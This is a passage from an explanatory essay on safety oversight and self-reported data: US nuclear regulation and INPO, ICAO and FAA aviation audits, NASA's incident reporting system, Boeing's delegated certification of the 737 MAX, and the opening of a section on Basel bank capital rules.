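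The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that merely meeting the regulations was not enough and urged the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", according to a 1991 review by GAO, the audit office of Congress. The utilities' chief executives had already begun to do this by incorporating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the commission released its final report, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.

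Reactor operators had a financial reason to hurry. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every operator in the country has to help pay if an accident does more damage than the plant's own insurance covers. Devanney, a blogger who thinks much more highly of INPO than of the federal regulator, points out that this made the plants insurers of one another. Another meltdown might also have turned the public against every reactor. Joseph Rees titled his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

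INPO puts pressure on a plant in four steps:

1. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experts on loan from other utilities spends roughly two weeks at the plant. They watch people work as well as checking equipment.
2. INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and gives the result to the utility's chief executive. It does not publish the grade.
3. At a yearly meeting, INPO shows the assembled chief executives one another's grades. Rees thought that embarrassment in front of peers was a large part of what made the system work.
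4. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, takes the grades into account when it sets premiums, so a bad grade costs money.

Mattson (1979), a federal official who met INPO's founders that August, noted that they already expected to make participation in INPO a condition of a planned mutual insurance scheme.

Confidential grades let plant staff speak more freely to inspectors, but the public cannot check them, whereas aviation has audit programmes that publish their results. The utilities also fund INPO and supply its directors, and field studies in other industries have found that auditors are lenient with the firms that pay them. INPO is somewhat better placed than an ordinary auditor because each utility shares the cost of accidents at other utilities' plants, and so has good reason to want those plants inspected strictly.

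INPO's grades were not enough on their own at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where peer pressure worked much better after the government closed the plant. According to Rees, INPO had warned the plant's owner about poor management for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's top two executives left in 1988.

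The system also depends on everybody joining, because a chief executive who is not at the yearly meeting has no grade to be embarrassed about. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several nuclear startups are reluctant to join.

### A table that fixes the response

For two decades after the accident, the NRC graded plants in a way that critics considered inconsistent and highly subjective. In 2000 it introduced the Reactor Oversight Process, which uses published measures. Every quarter, according to NRC's *ROP Framework*, each operator reports performance indicators such as the number of unplanned shutdowns and the amount of leakage from the cooling system. The NRC gives each figure a colour and posts it online, except for security figures, which it keeps secret. Green means normal performance, and white, yellow and red mark increasingly serious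 problems. Inspectors rate their own findings on the same scale.

The NRC then uses a table called the Action Matrix to decide what to do. In simplified form:

| Column | Typical results | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | All green | Routine inspections only |
| 2 | One or two whites | Regional inspectors examine the problem and its causes |
| 3 | Three whites in one area, or a yellow | A broader regional inspection |
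| 4 | Several yellows, or a red | Senior officials step in, with a plant-wide inspection and possible orders |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance | The plant may not operate |

Under the old system the NRC relied more on fines, which often came long after a violation and cost much less than the repairs. The table makes the consequences quicker and more predictable. It also leaves officials less room to be lenient with a plant they like, though the NRC's manual allows deviations.

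The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, maintains the rulebook for the indicators, *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013). The association and NRC staff decide disputed cases together. In 2010 they decided that a shutdown at the Wolf Creek plant counted as a shutdown with complications, and in 2011 that one at the Robinson plant did not. Industry influence over the definitions is a risk, but outsiders can read the definitions and the rulings.

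### Counting unplanned shutdowns

A scram is a rapid shutdown of a reactor. The indicator for unplanned scrams covers the last four quarters:

unplanned scrams × 7,000 / hours critical

A reactor is critical while it sustains a chain reaction, and 7,000 hours is about a year's running for a plant that operates 80% of the time. The indicator turns white above 3.0, yellow above 6.0 and red above 25.0. Take an invented plant:

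| Quarter | Unplanned scrams | Hours critical | Indicator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 2,000 | |
| 2 | 1 | 2,100 | |
| 3 | 2 | 1,900 | |
| 4 | 0 | 2,000 | 2.6 (green) |
| 5 | 1 | 1,900 | 3.5 (white) |

At the end of quarter 4, the plant has had three scrams in 8,000 hours, or 2.6 per 7,000 hours. A quarter later, the updated window has four scrams in 7,900 hours, or 3.5 per 7,000. That rate moves the plant to column 2 if everything else is green, and regional inspectors visit. With the same hours, it would take seven scrams to reach yellow and 29 to reach red.

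The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) explains the two methods used to set the thresholds. The NRC set the green limit so that about 95% of plants would have met it in the 1990s. It tied the upper limits to the risk of damage to the reactor core. Yellow begins where the extra scrams would add 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of core damage, and red begins at 1 in 10,000.

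Operators should scram a reactor by hand when in doubt. Counting those scrams might make them hesitate. The NRC (2002) tested changes to the indicator for six months, but the indicator still counts both manual and automatic scrams.

The main difference from the chemical-tank ratchet is that the standard does not rise. The scram thresholds are the same as in 2000, although plants have improved a lot since then. Fixed thresholds avoid the ratchet effect, but nearly all the indicators are now green, so they do little to distinguish between plants. Most of the pressure to go beyond the minimum comes from INPO, whose standard of excellence can rise with the best plants.

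### What improved, and why

American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, according to the US Energy Information Administration. This share, called the capacity factor, reached 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000, and has stayed around or above 90% most of the time since. By the industry's count, unplanned automatic shutdowns, or scrams, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to around one in the early 1990s.

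Later official figures also show improvement. NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) reports that yearly scrams since 2020 have been about half those in the first five years of the Reactor Oversight Process, despite a slight recent rise. Accident precursors, events that raise the risk of core damage, have fallen by about 60% since 2000. The average number of indicators worse than green was 86% lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014.

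The cause of the improvement is much harder to establish. Every operator joined INPO at about the same time, so there are no similar reactors outside INPO to compare. The NRC also imposed many new requirements after the accident, and operators gained experience. The NRC staff credit "many factors", including better maintenance and added safety equipment. In a vote, one NRC commissioner also credited equipment that plants installed after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. INPO's Jeff Place, in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), gives the utilities most of the credit.

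Plant closures also make the trends harder to interpret. Thirteen reactors have shut permanently since 2000. The NRC found much the same trends per operating reactor, but that average would improve if the worst reactors were the ones that closed.

The effect of ownership is better documented, because some states deregulated their electricity markets and others did not. In "Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency" (2012), Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram compared reactors that utilities sold to independent companies with those they kept. Deregulation and consolidation were associated with a gain of about 10% in operating performance, mostly from fewer and shorter outages. The profit motive therefore probably explains a good part of the later rise in capacity factor. Hausman's "Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety" (2014) found no sign that the sales made reactors less safe. The record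 fits the view that INPO and the NRC made plants safer, but the evidence does not support crediting either one alone.

### Corrosion under green ratings

Davis-Besse, the plant with the near miss in 1977, had a far more serious problem in 2002. Cooling water containing boric acid had been leaking for years through a cracked nozzle in the reactor lid, and the acid had eaten a hole about six inches deep through the steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch.

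Davis-Besse's indicators were green. One measured leakage, but this leak was too slow to trigger it, and none measured corrosion. The NRC had reason to expect such gaps. When it first tested the indicators on 17 reactors, they generally distinguished poor plants from superior ones but were less good at identifying average ones, a group that included Davis-Besse.

In August 2001, after finding cracks at other plants, the NRC asked operators to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for its spring refuelling. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant but agreed to let it run until 16 February 2002. In early March, workers were repairing a cracked nozzle when it moved unexpectedly. They cleared away the deposits around it and found the hole.

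The NRC's inspector general later concluded that concern about the cost to FirstEnergy had strongly influenced the decision to wait. The company had also misled the NRC about how thoroughly it had inspected the lid. In 2006 it admitted that employees had knowingly made false statements and agreed to pay $28 million. There were also physical warnings, including rust that repeatedly clogged the filters of radiation monitors. Someone looking for the cause of the rust could have found the problem, which a quarterly table of indicators could not show.

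### Falsified records in Japan

The scandal at Tokyo Electric Power, which owned the Fukushima plants, involved falsification. In 1989 Kei Sugaoka, an inspector working for General Electric, found cracks in a steam dryer inside a reactor at Fukushima Daiichi. He later said the utility had him edit the cracks out of the inspection video. He reported this to the Japanese government in 2000, after General Electric laid him off.

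The authorities passed his name to Tokyo Electric and took two years to make the matter public. In August 2002 they announced 29 suspected cases of falsified inspection or repair records, dating back to the 1980s. The company's chairman and president resigned, and by April 2003 all 17 of its reactors were shut down for inspections.

An outsider can't see a cracked dryer inside a sealed reactor, so the owner's record gave little assurance. A scram is much harder to hide because the plant stops sending power to the grid and, in the United States, at least two NRC inspectors work permanently at each site. The scram count is therefore fairly reliable even though the operator reports it, but it misses problems that don't cause a scram.

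### Whether the rules went too far

Critics of American nuclear regulation think it tightened until it stopped construction. Between 1954 and 1978, the United States authorised 133 reactors that were later completed, according to President Trump's executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). Only two reactors authorised since then have entered commercial operation, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. They cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate.

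The accident can't be the whole explanation, since the break in those figures comes a year before it. Utilities had already been cancelling orders as growth in electricity demand slowed and interest rates rose. "Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction" (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that the cost of a reactor's containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules explained only part of the increase. Low productivity on building sites also contributed. Still, regulators did demand changes to plants that were already half built, which made those changes more expensive.

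The critics' favourite example is the rule that operators must keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which requires them to keep reducing doses below the legal limit where practical. The limit for a plant worker is 5 rem a year, but a typical measurable dose is around a tenth of a rem. The rule can work as a ratchet with no end point, because a cheaper way to reduce doses makes a lower dose "reasonably achievable".

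The word "reasonably" is supposed to prevent this by letting operators weigh costs. Suppose better shielding would spare 100 workers 0.1 rem each, a total of 10 person-rem. The NRC has valued a person-rem at about $5,200, so the shielding would be worth about $52,000. That value is based on the assumption that risk is proportional to dose down to zero, at roughly 5 fatal cancers per 10,000 person-rem. On this assumption, the shielding would prevent 0.005 deaths. If small doses are harmless, as some critics believe, it would prevent none and be worth nothing. The executive order says the proportional model lacks a sound scientific basis. Most radiation protection bodies still use it, partly because effects at such low doses are too small to measure directly.

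Since the 1980s, the backfit rule has limited the new requirements the NRC can impose on existing plants. The NRC must show that a new requirement would substantially increase safety and that the benefit justifies the cost, with some exceptions, notably for measures necessary to provide adequate protection. Among other things, the staff considers whether a change would reduce a reactor's yearly chance of core damage by 1 in 100,000. Across a hundred reactors, that reduction would prevent an average of one core-damage accident every thousand years.

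After Fukushima, the NRC used the rule's adequate-protection exception to order backup pumps and power supplies without applying the cost test. Its staff also recommended filters on the emergency vents of older reactors, but estimated that the costs would exceed the benefits the staff could quantify. The commissioners did not require the filters. Supporters of the rule would call that a sensible saving, though people who live near those reactors may disagree. A ratchet needs an obstacle to loosening requirements, but this rule makes them harder to tighten and does nothing to stop the NRC from loosening them.

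### The rewriting of 2025–2026

On 23 May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The order set an 18-month limit for deciding on a new reactor and called for "stringent thresholds" before the NRC may demand design changes during construction. It also directed the NRC to reconsider ALARA and to weigh the economic benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, and it named AI among the industries that need the electricity.

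Oversight of existing plants changed first. On 25 March 2026 the commissioners approved a plan that, with related changes, reduces routine inspection hours by 38%, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. At a typical site with two reactors, that would cut annual hours from 2,012 to about 1,250. The NRC justified the reduction by the improvement in scrams, precursors and other results since 2000, so the reports led it to loosen its oversight.

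It is reasonable to inspect good plants less, but some details of the NRC staff's proposals are harder to defend. The staff proposed to end the separate inspection that verifies operators' indicators and move its important parts into other inspections, because it had turned up very few problems. But operators may report accurately partly because they expect someone to check. The staff also recommended spending fewer inspection hours on boric acid corrosion, the problem at Davis-Besse.

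Inspectors will also document fewer minor findings. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) describes new numerical thresholds that a problem must meet. These may make inspectors more consistent, but the number of findings will probably fall even if the plants stay the same, so later counts will be a weaker measure of whether the lighter inspections are working. However, Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that the commissioners ordered a review of the new engineering inspections after 24 months.

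The wider rewriting missed its deadline. The order required final rules by 23 November 2026, but in September the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the work to run well into 2027, according to Murphy (2026), in *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*. The main pieces stood as follows in late 2026:

| Rule | What it does | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test data | Lets applicants use results from government demonstration reactors | Final in October |
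| Contested hearings | Aims to finish most in about a year and the simplest in six months | Final in October |
| Safety advisory committee | Focuses reviews on new or safety-significant issues | Direct final rule announced in November |
| Reactor licensing | Eases licensing and siting rules, and covers design changes during construction | Proposed in July |
| Radiation protection | Replaces ALARA but keeps the dose limits | Proposed in July |

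The first of these still requires applicants to show that a commercial reactor meets the NRC's standards, as Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports. The advisory committee, a panel of independent experts, still exists, but with a narrower role. Congress created it by statute, so the order could only tell the NRC to reduce it to the minimum the law requires.

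The radiation rule would be the most significant revision of those standards since 1991, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). In July the NRC planned to finish it on 31 December, but by September the date had moved to 17 February 2027, according to a timetable from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). The rule would replace ALARA with a requirement that operators take stricter precautions as a worker's expected dose approaches the limit. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, reports that Nieh thinks this only removes ambiguity and that the NRC expects industry practice to keep doses low. Doses may well stay low at large existing plants, which have equipment and habits built around ALARA. A company designing a new reactor would have less reason to pay for shielding that the rules no longer require.

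The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, says the president's orders compromised the NRC's political independence, in part by requiring it to send rule changes to the White House for approval. But Nieh told Murphy that the NRC still makes its own decisions and will not approve an unsafe reactor.

If the NRC drops ALARA, the backfit rule could make it hard to restore. Restoring ALARA at existing plants would probably count as a new requirement, so the NRC would have to show a substantial gain in safety that was worth the cost, a test it does not have to pass to remove ALARA.

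## Aviation safety audits and incident reports

INPO has kept its grades of nuclear plants confidential for more than forty years. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, also kept its assessments of national aviation regulators confidential when it began them in 1995. Over the next thirteen years, the regulators lost that privacy through a ratchet in which each step made the duty to report stricter.

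ICAO writes minimum safety standards for international flights, and each country applies them through its own regulator, which licenses pilots and inspects airlines. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries must accept one another's licences and aircraft certificates if these meet the minimum. So every country depends on regulators abroad, but before the 1990s, countries had little way of knowing how well those regulators worked.

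### The American ratings

In January 1990 an Avianca airliner from Colombia ran out of fuel while waiting to land in New York and crashed, killing 73 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, responded by sending inspectors to assess its counterparts abroad. The FAA's *Public Disclosure of the Results of Foreign Civil Aviation Authority Assessments* (1994) reports that two thirds of the first thirty or so regulators assessed fell short in some way.

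The FAA kept its audit results confidential until consumer groups pressed the Clinton administration to publish them. In September 1994 the government named nine countries whose airlines could not fly to the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Safety Concerns Lead U.S. to Bar Airlines of 9 Countries*. Six of them could keep some flights by leasing aircraft and crews from a country with approved oversight.

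The FAA rates each country's aviation regulator, so a careful airline can suffer for its government's failings. The ratings are now Category 1 and the lower Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country can usually keep their existing American routes but cannot add any, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those carriers' flights under a shared flight number. These limits cost the carriers money, which gives them a reason to lobby their own government for stricter oversight. After a downgrade in 2019, Malaysia overhauled its regulator and regained Category 1 in October 2022 (Civil Aviation Authority of Malaysia, *The Restoration of Malaysia's Air Safety Rating to Category 1*).

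Ratings also go out of date. A group of eastern Caribbean states passed in 1994 but was in Category 2 by April 2025, according to FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025). In 2013 the FAA began removing countries from its list if they had no air service to the United States. FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change* (2013) explains that the agency had little contact with these countries' regulators and that its information about them could become "stale and unreliable".

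### How ICAO's audits became public

ICAO's own programme moved more slowly because its members had to agree to each step.

| Year | Audits | Who could see the results | What prompted the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 | Voluntary | The assessed country | Some governments complained that ICAO could not check compliance |
| 1999 | Mandatory | All governments, in summary | The voluntary assessments found problems worldwide |
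| 2004 | Mandatory, covering more subjects | All governments, in full | Dozens of countries had made little progress |
| 2008 | Mandatory | The public, at least as a chart | The heads of national regulators had set a deadline |
| 2013 | Continuous monitoring | The public, with updated scores | The six-year audit cycle had ended |

Voluntary assessments made mandatory audits possible. Within two years, 67 countries had volunteered, according to ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits*, and their results showed that weak oversight was a worldwide problem. In 1998 ICAO's members voted to make the audits mandatory. Fifty-three African states supported mandatory audits but wanted the findings kept confidential. They had reason to worry, since another government could use a published failure to ban a country's airlines.

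By 2004, follow-up visits had shown that 36 countries had made little progress in fixing their problems. *Leading a Quest for Transparency* (Rosenkrans, 2007) reports that a proposal to name them publicly failed that November. France had argued for publishing the full audits. In January 2004, an Egyptian charter plane had crashed into the Red Sea, killing 148 people, most of them French.

In March 2006 the heads of the national regulators agreed on a softer approach. Each country would choose whether to release its results, but after 23 March 2008 ICAO would name those that refused. By the end of 2006, 87 of 189 members had consented. When the deadline passed, ICAO named six holdouts: Iran, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Sierra Leone, Swaziland and Zimbabwe. Less than four months later, every country it had audited had agreed to release its results.

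ICAO could not fine anybody, so much of the pressure on countries came from the threat of being named. A country that did not publish when nearly all the others did would invite suspicion. Secrecy was also becoming less useful, because the United States already published ratings and the European Union published its first list of banned airlines in the same month as the 2006 agreement. The new duty was modest, since a country could meet it with a one-page chart, according to AeroSafety World (2008).

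This is a good example of reports causing a rule to tighten. The voluntary assessments led to mandatory ones, and the poor follow-up results led to publication. ICAO tightened disclosure, but it still doesn't penalize countries with bad scores. The penalties come from governments that restrict those countries' airlines.

### The effective implementation score

ICAO summarises each audit as an "effective implementation" score:

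satisfactory answers / applicable questions × 100

The auditors used a list of 790 questions in 2022–2024. A hypothetical country builds no aircraft, so 90 of the questions do not apply to it. If 480 of its other 700 answers are satisfactory, it scores 68.6%. Correcting 35 failures would bring it to 515 satisfactory answers and a score of 73.6%.

Every audit question carries the same weight, so a country gains the same five points whether it rewrites 35 procedures or starts inspecting airlines that nobody had inspected before. ICAO also calculates a separate score for the questions that most affect safety, but governments advertise the overall score.

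African Pilot (2026) reports that Nigeria's overall score rose from 70.23% to 91.45% in April 2026. Its score for aerodromes rose by 37.9 points to 95.16%. The aerodrome figures are consistent with 124 applicable questions, with 71 satisfactory answers at the 2023 audit and 118 in 2026. The new score came from a validation mission, in which ICAO checks whether a country has corrected earlier failures. Because these missions focus on the failed questions, they are much more likely to raise a score than to reveal that something has deteriorated.

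ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* compares successive full audits of the same countries over ten years. Scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.8 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.3. Auditors who were merely approving paperwork would probably not have lowered so many scores.

The global average was 61% in about 2013, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Among the 159 countries in ICAO's ten-year comparison, the average rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. In April 2026 African Pilot gave the global average as 70.4%, and in July 2026 ICAO put the 2025 average at 69%. The questions and the set of countries have changed, so a difference of a point or two means little.

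The average also hides where the progress came from. ICAO divides oversight into eight elements, and it classes the last three as implementation:

| Element of oversight | 2014 | 2024 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 | +4.4 |
| Operating regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 | +9.1 |
| Organisation of the regulator | 60.8 | 72.6 | +11.8 |
| Qualified staff | 48.5 | 63.2 | +14.7 |
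| Technical guidance | 63.8 | 71.7 | +7.9 |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 | +4.6 |
| Surveillance of the industry | 58.6 | 63.1 | +4.5 |
| Resolution of safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 | +2.0 |

The first five rose by an average of 9.6 points, the last three by only 3.7. Countries have become better equipped to oversee airlines but only slightly better at getting problems fixed. The checking method may contribute to the gap, because ICAO can confirm from its headquarters that a country has passed a new regulation but usually has to send people to see whether inspectors are doing their job. New audit questions took effect in August 2026, and ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) describes training auditors to tell whether a process is in use or exists only formally.

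ICAO also cannot monitor countries as often as the term "continuous monitoring" suggests. In 2025 it carried out 20 activities, while seven others were postponed. At that rate, it would need almost ten years to reach each of its 193 members once. The programme's new deputy director wants to explore a time limit on audit results. Without one, a country can benefit from a good score long after its best inspectors have left.

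### Scores and crashes

*International Standardization Compliance in Aviation* (Spence, 2013) found that countries that follow more of ICAO's standards tend to have lower fatality rates, regardless of their wealth or the size of their commercial aviation. According to Flight Safety Foundation, ICAO has also found that its audit scores correlate with accident rates. This is reasonable evidence that the scores measure something relevant to safety. But a government that runs a good regulator probably also runs good airports and air traffic control, and a comparison between countries cannot easily isolate the regulator's effect.

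ICAO's evidence that the audits themselves prevented crashes is weaker. ICAO took the lowest fatal accident rate of 1975–1999, applied it to the growing traffic of later years, and compared the result with the much smaller number of crashes that happened. This assumes that safety would have stopped improving in 1999 without the audits. Aircraft were getting safer anyway, notably through cockpit systems that warn pilots of high ground ahead. ICAO does credit technology and other measures alongside the audits.

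It is even harder to tell whether an American downgrade prevents accidents. Airlines had four fatal accidents in 38 million flights in 2025, or 0.11 per million. At that rate, a country with 100,000 flights a year would have one fatal accident about every ninety years. If its airlines were ten times as dangerous, it would still have only one every nine years. A downgrade could make flying in such a country much safer without visibly changing its crash record. The airlines may also fly less while the restrictions last, which would reduce accidents without making any flight safer.

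Deaths are an even noisier measure. From 2024 to 2025, fatal accidents fell from ten to four, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash killed 260 people. Regulators therefore need to learn from events that did not kill anyone.

### Reporting to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

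The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 and promised limited immunity to people who filed reports. Few people used it, because the FAA could also suspend their licences. The FAA then asked NASA, which knows aviation well but cannot punish pilots, to receive the reports instead. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 to pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others in the industry.

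A report goes through the following steps:

1. The reporter describes the event and gives a name and contact details, so that an analyst can call with questions.
2. NASA screens the report for urgent hazards. If it finds one, it alerts the FAA or another organisation that can act, without naming the reporter.
3. NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy. The slip is the reporter's proof of having filed.
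4. NASA analyses a selection of the reports in full and puts them, without names, in a public database.

The FAA may not use a report as evidence against the person who filed it. It can still learn of the violation in another way, for example from radar. In that case the FAA may record a violation, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend the licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
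- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the person to have committed another violation in the previous five years.
- The person sent the report to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the time when he or she learned of it or should have.

Suppose a pilot strays 500 feet from the assigned altitude on 1 March and notices at once. A report sent to NASA by 11 March protects the pilot's licence, even if a controller has already told the FAA. The report gives no protection from a penalty if the pilot left the altitude on purpose. The scheme doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports about them to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

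The system has recently received around 100,000 reports a year, and more than two million since 1976. Reporters would probably file far fewer if they feared the consequences. They also have no reason to hide good performance, because no one's next target depends on the reports. Proposals for near-miss reporting in AI often cite the system as a model.

Because pilots choose whether to file, the totals are a poor guide to how often incidents happen. Suppose that pilots stray from their assigned altitude 1,000 times in one year and report 10% of the cases, or 100. The next year, after an airline encourages its crews to file, they stray only 800 times but report 25% of the cases, or 200. Reports have doubled even though the number of cases has fallen by a fifth. Immunity also skews which incidents get reported, since a pilot whose error showed up on radar has more to gain from filing than one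 whose error nobody saw.

NASA warns users of the database that the number of reports of a problem is only a minimum for the number of events. It also does not verify each account, so a single report is not a reliable record. A regulator could not sensibly set a limit on the number of reports, and an airline facing such a limit would discourage its crews from filing. The reports are most useful for finding a hazard that nobody was counting, such as a confusing chart.

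Safety data can prevent accidents only if someone acts on it. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National airport, killing 67 people. In its preliminary report, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and a commercial plane near the airport were within about a mile of each other horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. In 85 cases they were much closer. These figures came from data already available to the FAA, which permanently closed the helicopter route to most traffic only after the collision.

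### What Boeing certified for itself

ICAO lets a regulator delegate work but holds it responsible for the result, and ICAO's auditors ask whether the regulator supervises those it delegates to. The United States scores well above the global average in these audits. Yet its regulator approved the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

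The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do this on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees work in a special unit. Boeing divided the certification of the MAX into 91 plans, and by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of them to that unit, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

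Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had added it because the MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled in some steep manoeuvres. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In both crashes that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

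Boeing first designed MCAS to act only at high speed, moving the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 it extended the system to low speeds and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within about four seconds. On that assumption, a failure was not serious enough to require a second sensor.

There was a commercial reason to present the system as minor. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their pilots from older 737s to the MAX without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required any. A House committee's 2020 report and Boeing's 2021 settlement with the Justice Department describe several things that the company failed to tell the FAA:

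- The FAA group that decides on pilot training did not learn that MCAS now worked at low speeds. Boeing had asked the group to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and it agreed.
- In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a malfunction and judged the outcome catastrophic.
- A warning that the plane's two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft. Boeing discovered this in 2017 but did not tell the FAA until after the first crash.

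Boeing admitted in the settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the training group. A jury later acquitted the only one charged. The FAA was also at fault. Some of its flight-test staff knew about the change to MCAS, but an international panel of regulators found that information about the system reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that did not talk to each other enough.

Boeing's authorised employees were supposed to represent the FAA, but their careers depended on Boeing. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. Their approval gave little assurance of safety, because Boeing could get it almost as easily for a dangerous design as for a safe one, and the FAA often had no independent way to tell the difference.

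After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came three months after that analysis. Most other major regulators grounded the MAX before the FAA did, although they had originally relied on its approval.

### The 2020 law and the return of delegated powers

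Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but addressed the weaknesses that the crashes had exposed. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can change the plane's path without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the individual employees who act for it, and the act prohibits managers from putting undue pressure on them. Before it delegates approval of a critical design feature, the FAA must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond.

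Congress made exceptions to one requirement almost as soon as it began to bind. The law gave manufacturers two years to get new models certified without a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Boeing was going to miss the deadline with the smaller MAX 7 and the larger MAX 10, and in December 2022 Congress exempted both. In return, it required two safety improvements across the MAX fleet, including another source of the data whose errors had triggered MCAS. Pilots may have been safer with consistent controls across the MAX family, as Boeing argued, but the episode showed that a manufacturer with unfinished planes could get a deadline removed.

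In 2019, the FAA withdrew Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX, the final approval each new plane needs before delivery. It did the same for the 787 in 2022, after production defects. In September 2025, it partly restored this power for both models, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA had already granted a three-year renewal, starting in June 2025, of Boeing's broader authority to act on the agency's behalf.

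The FAA has been stricter about how fast Boeing builds. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled its bolts. The FAA then capped MAX production at 38 a month, and raised the cap to 42 in October 2025 after its inspectors had reviewed the production lines. The review served as a gate that Boeing had a strong financial interest in passing. The FAA and Boeing also issue the certificates in alternate weeks, which gives the FAA a useful check because it can compare the defects Boeing finds in its weeks with those federal inspectors find in theirs.

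## Bank capital rules and self-reported risk

Boeing's employees certified much of the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf. Large banks similarly calculate the risk figures that help determine how much capital they must have. Bank regulators found a good way to check one of those figures, and economists have since used it to study when banks understate their risks.

### What capital is for

Capital is the money shareholders have put into a bank, plus the profits the bank has kept. It is a source of funding, like deposits, rather than cash held in reserve. Suppose a bank makes $100 million of loans with $92 million from depositors and $8 million from shareholders. If borrowers fail to repay $5 million, the shareholders bear the loss and the depositors are safe. If borrowers fail to repay $10 million, the shareholders lose everything and the bank can't repay all its depositors.

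Shareholders often prefer that a bank hold less capital, because this raises their return. A profit of $1 million is a 12.5% return on $8 million of capital but a 20% return on $5 million. Other people bear part of the added risk, because governments insure deposits and tend to rescue big banks.

Central bank governors from the Group of Ten countries founded the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after the failure of the West German bank Herstatt. The committee writes standards for bank supervision, which have no legal force in a country until that country adopts them.

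| Step | Main change | What prompted it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basel I, 1988 | Capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets | Thin capital at international banks, exposed by the Latin American debt crisis |
| Market-risk amendment, 1996 | Capital against trading losses, which banks could estimate with their own models | The growth of trading, and banks' objections to a more rigid plan |
| Basel II, 2004 | Banks could use their own models for loans too | Banks' preference for the riskier loans within each Basel I category |
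| Basel III, from 2010 | More capital of better quality, and limits on total borrowing | The financial crisis of 2007–2009 |
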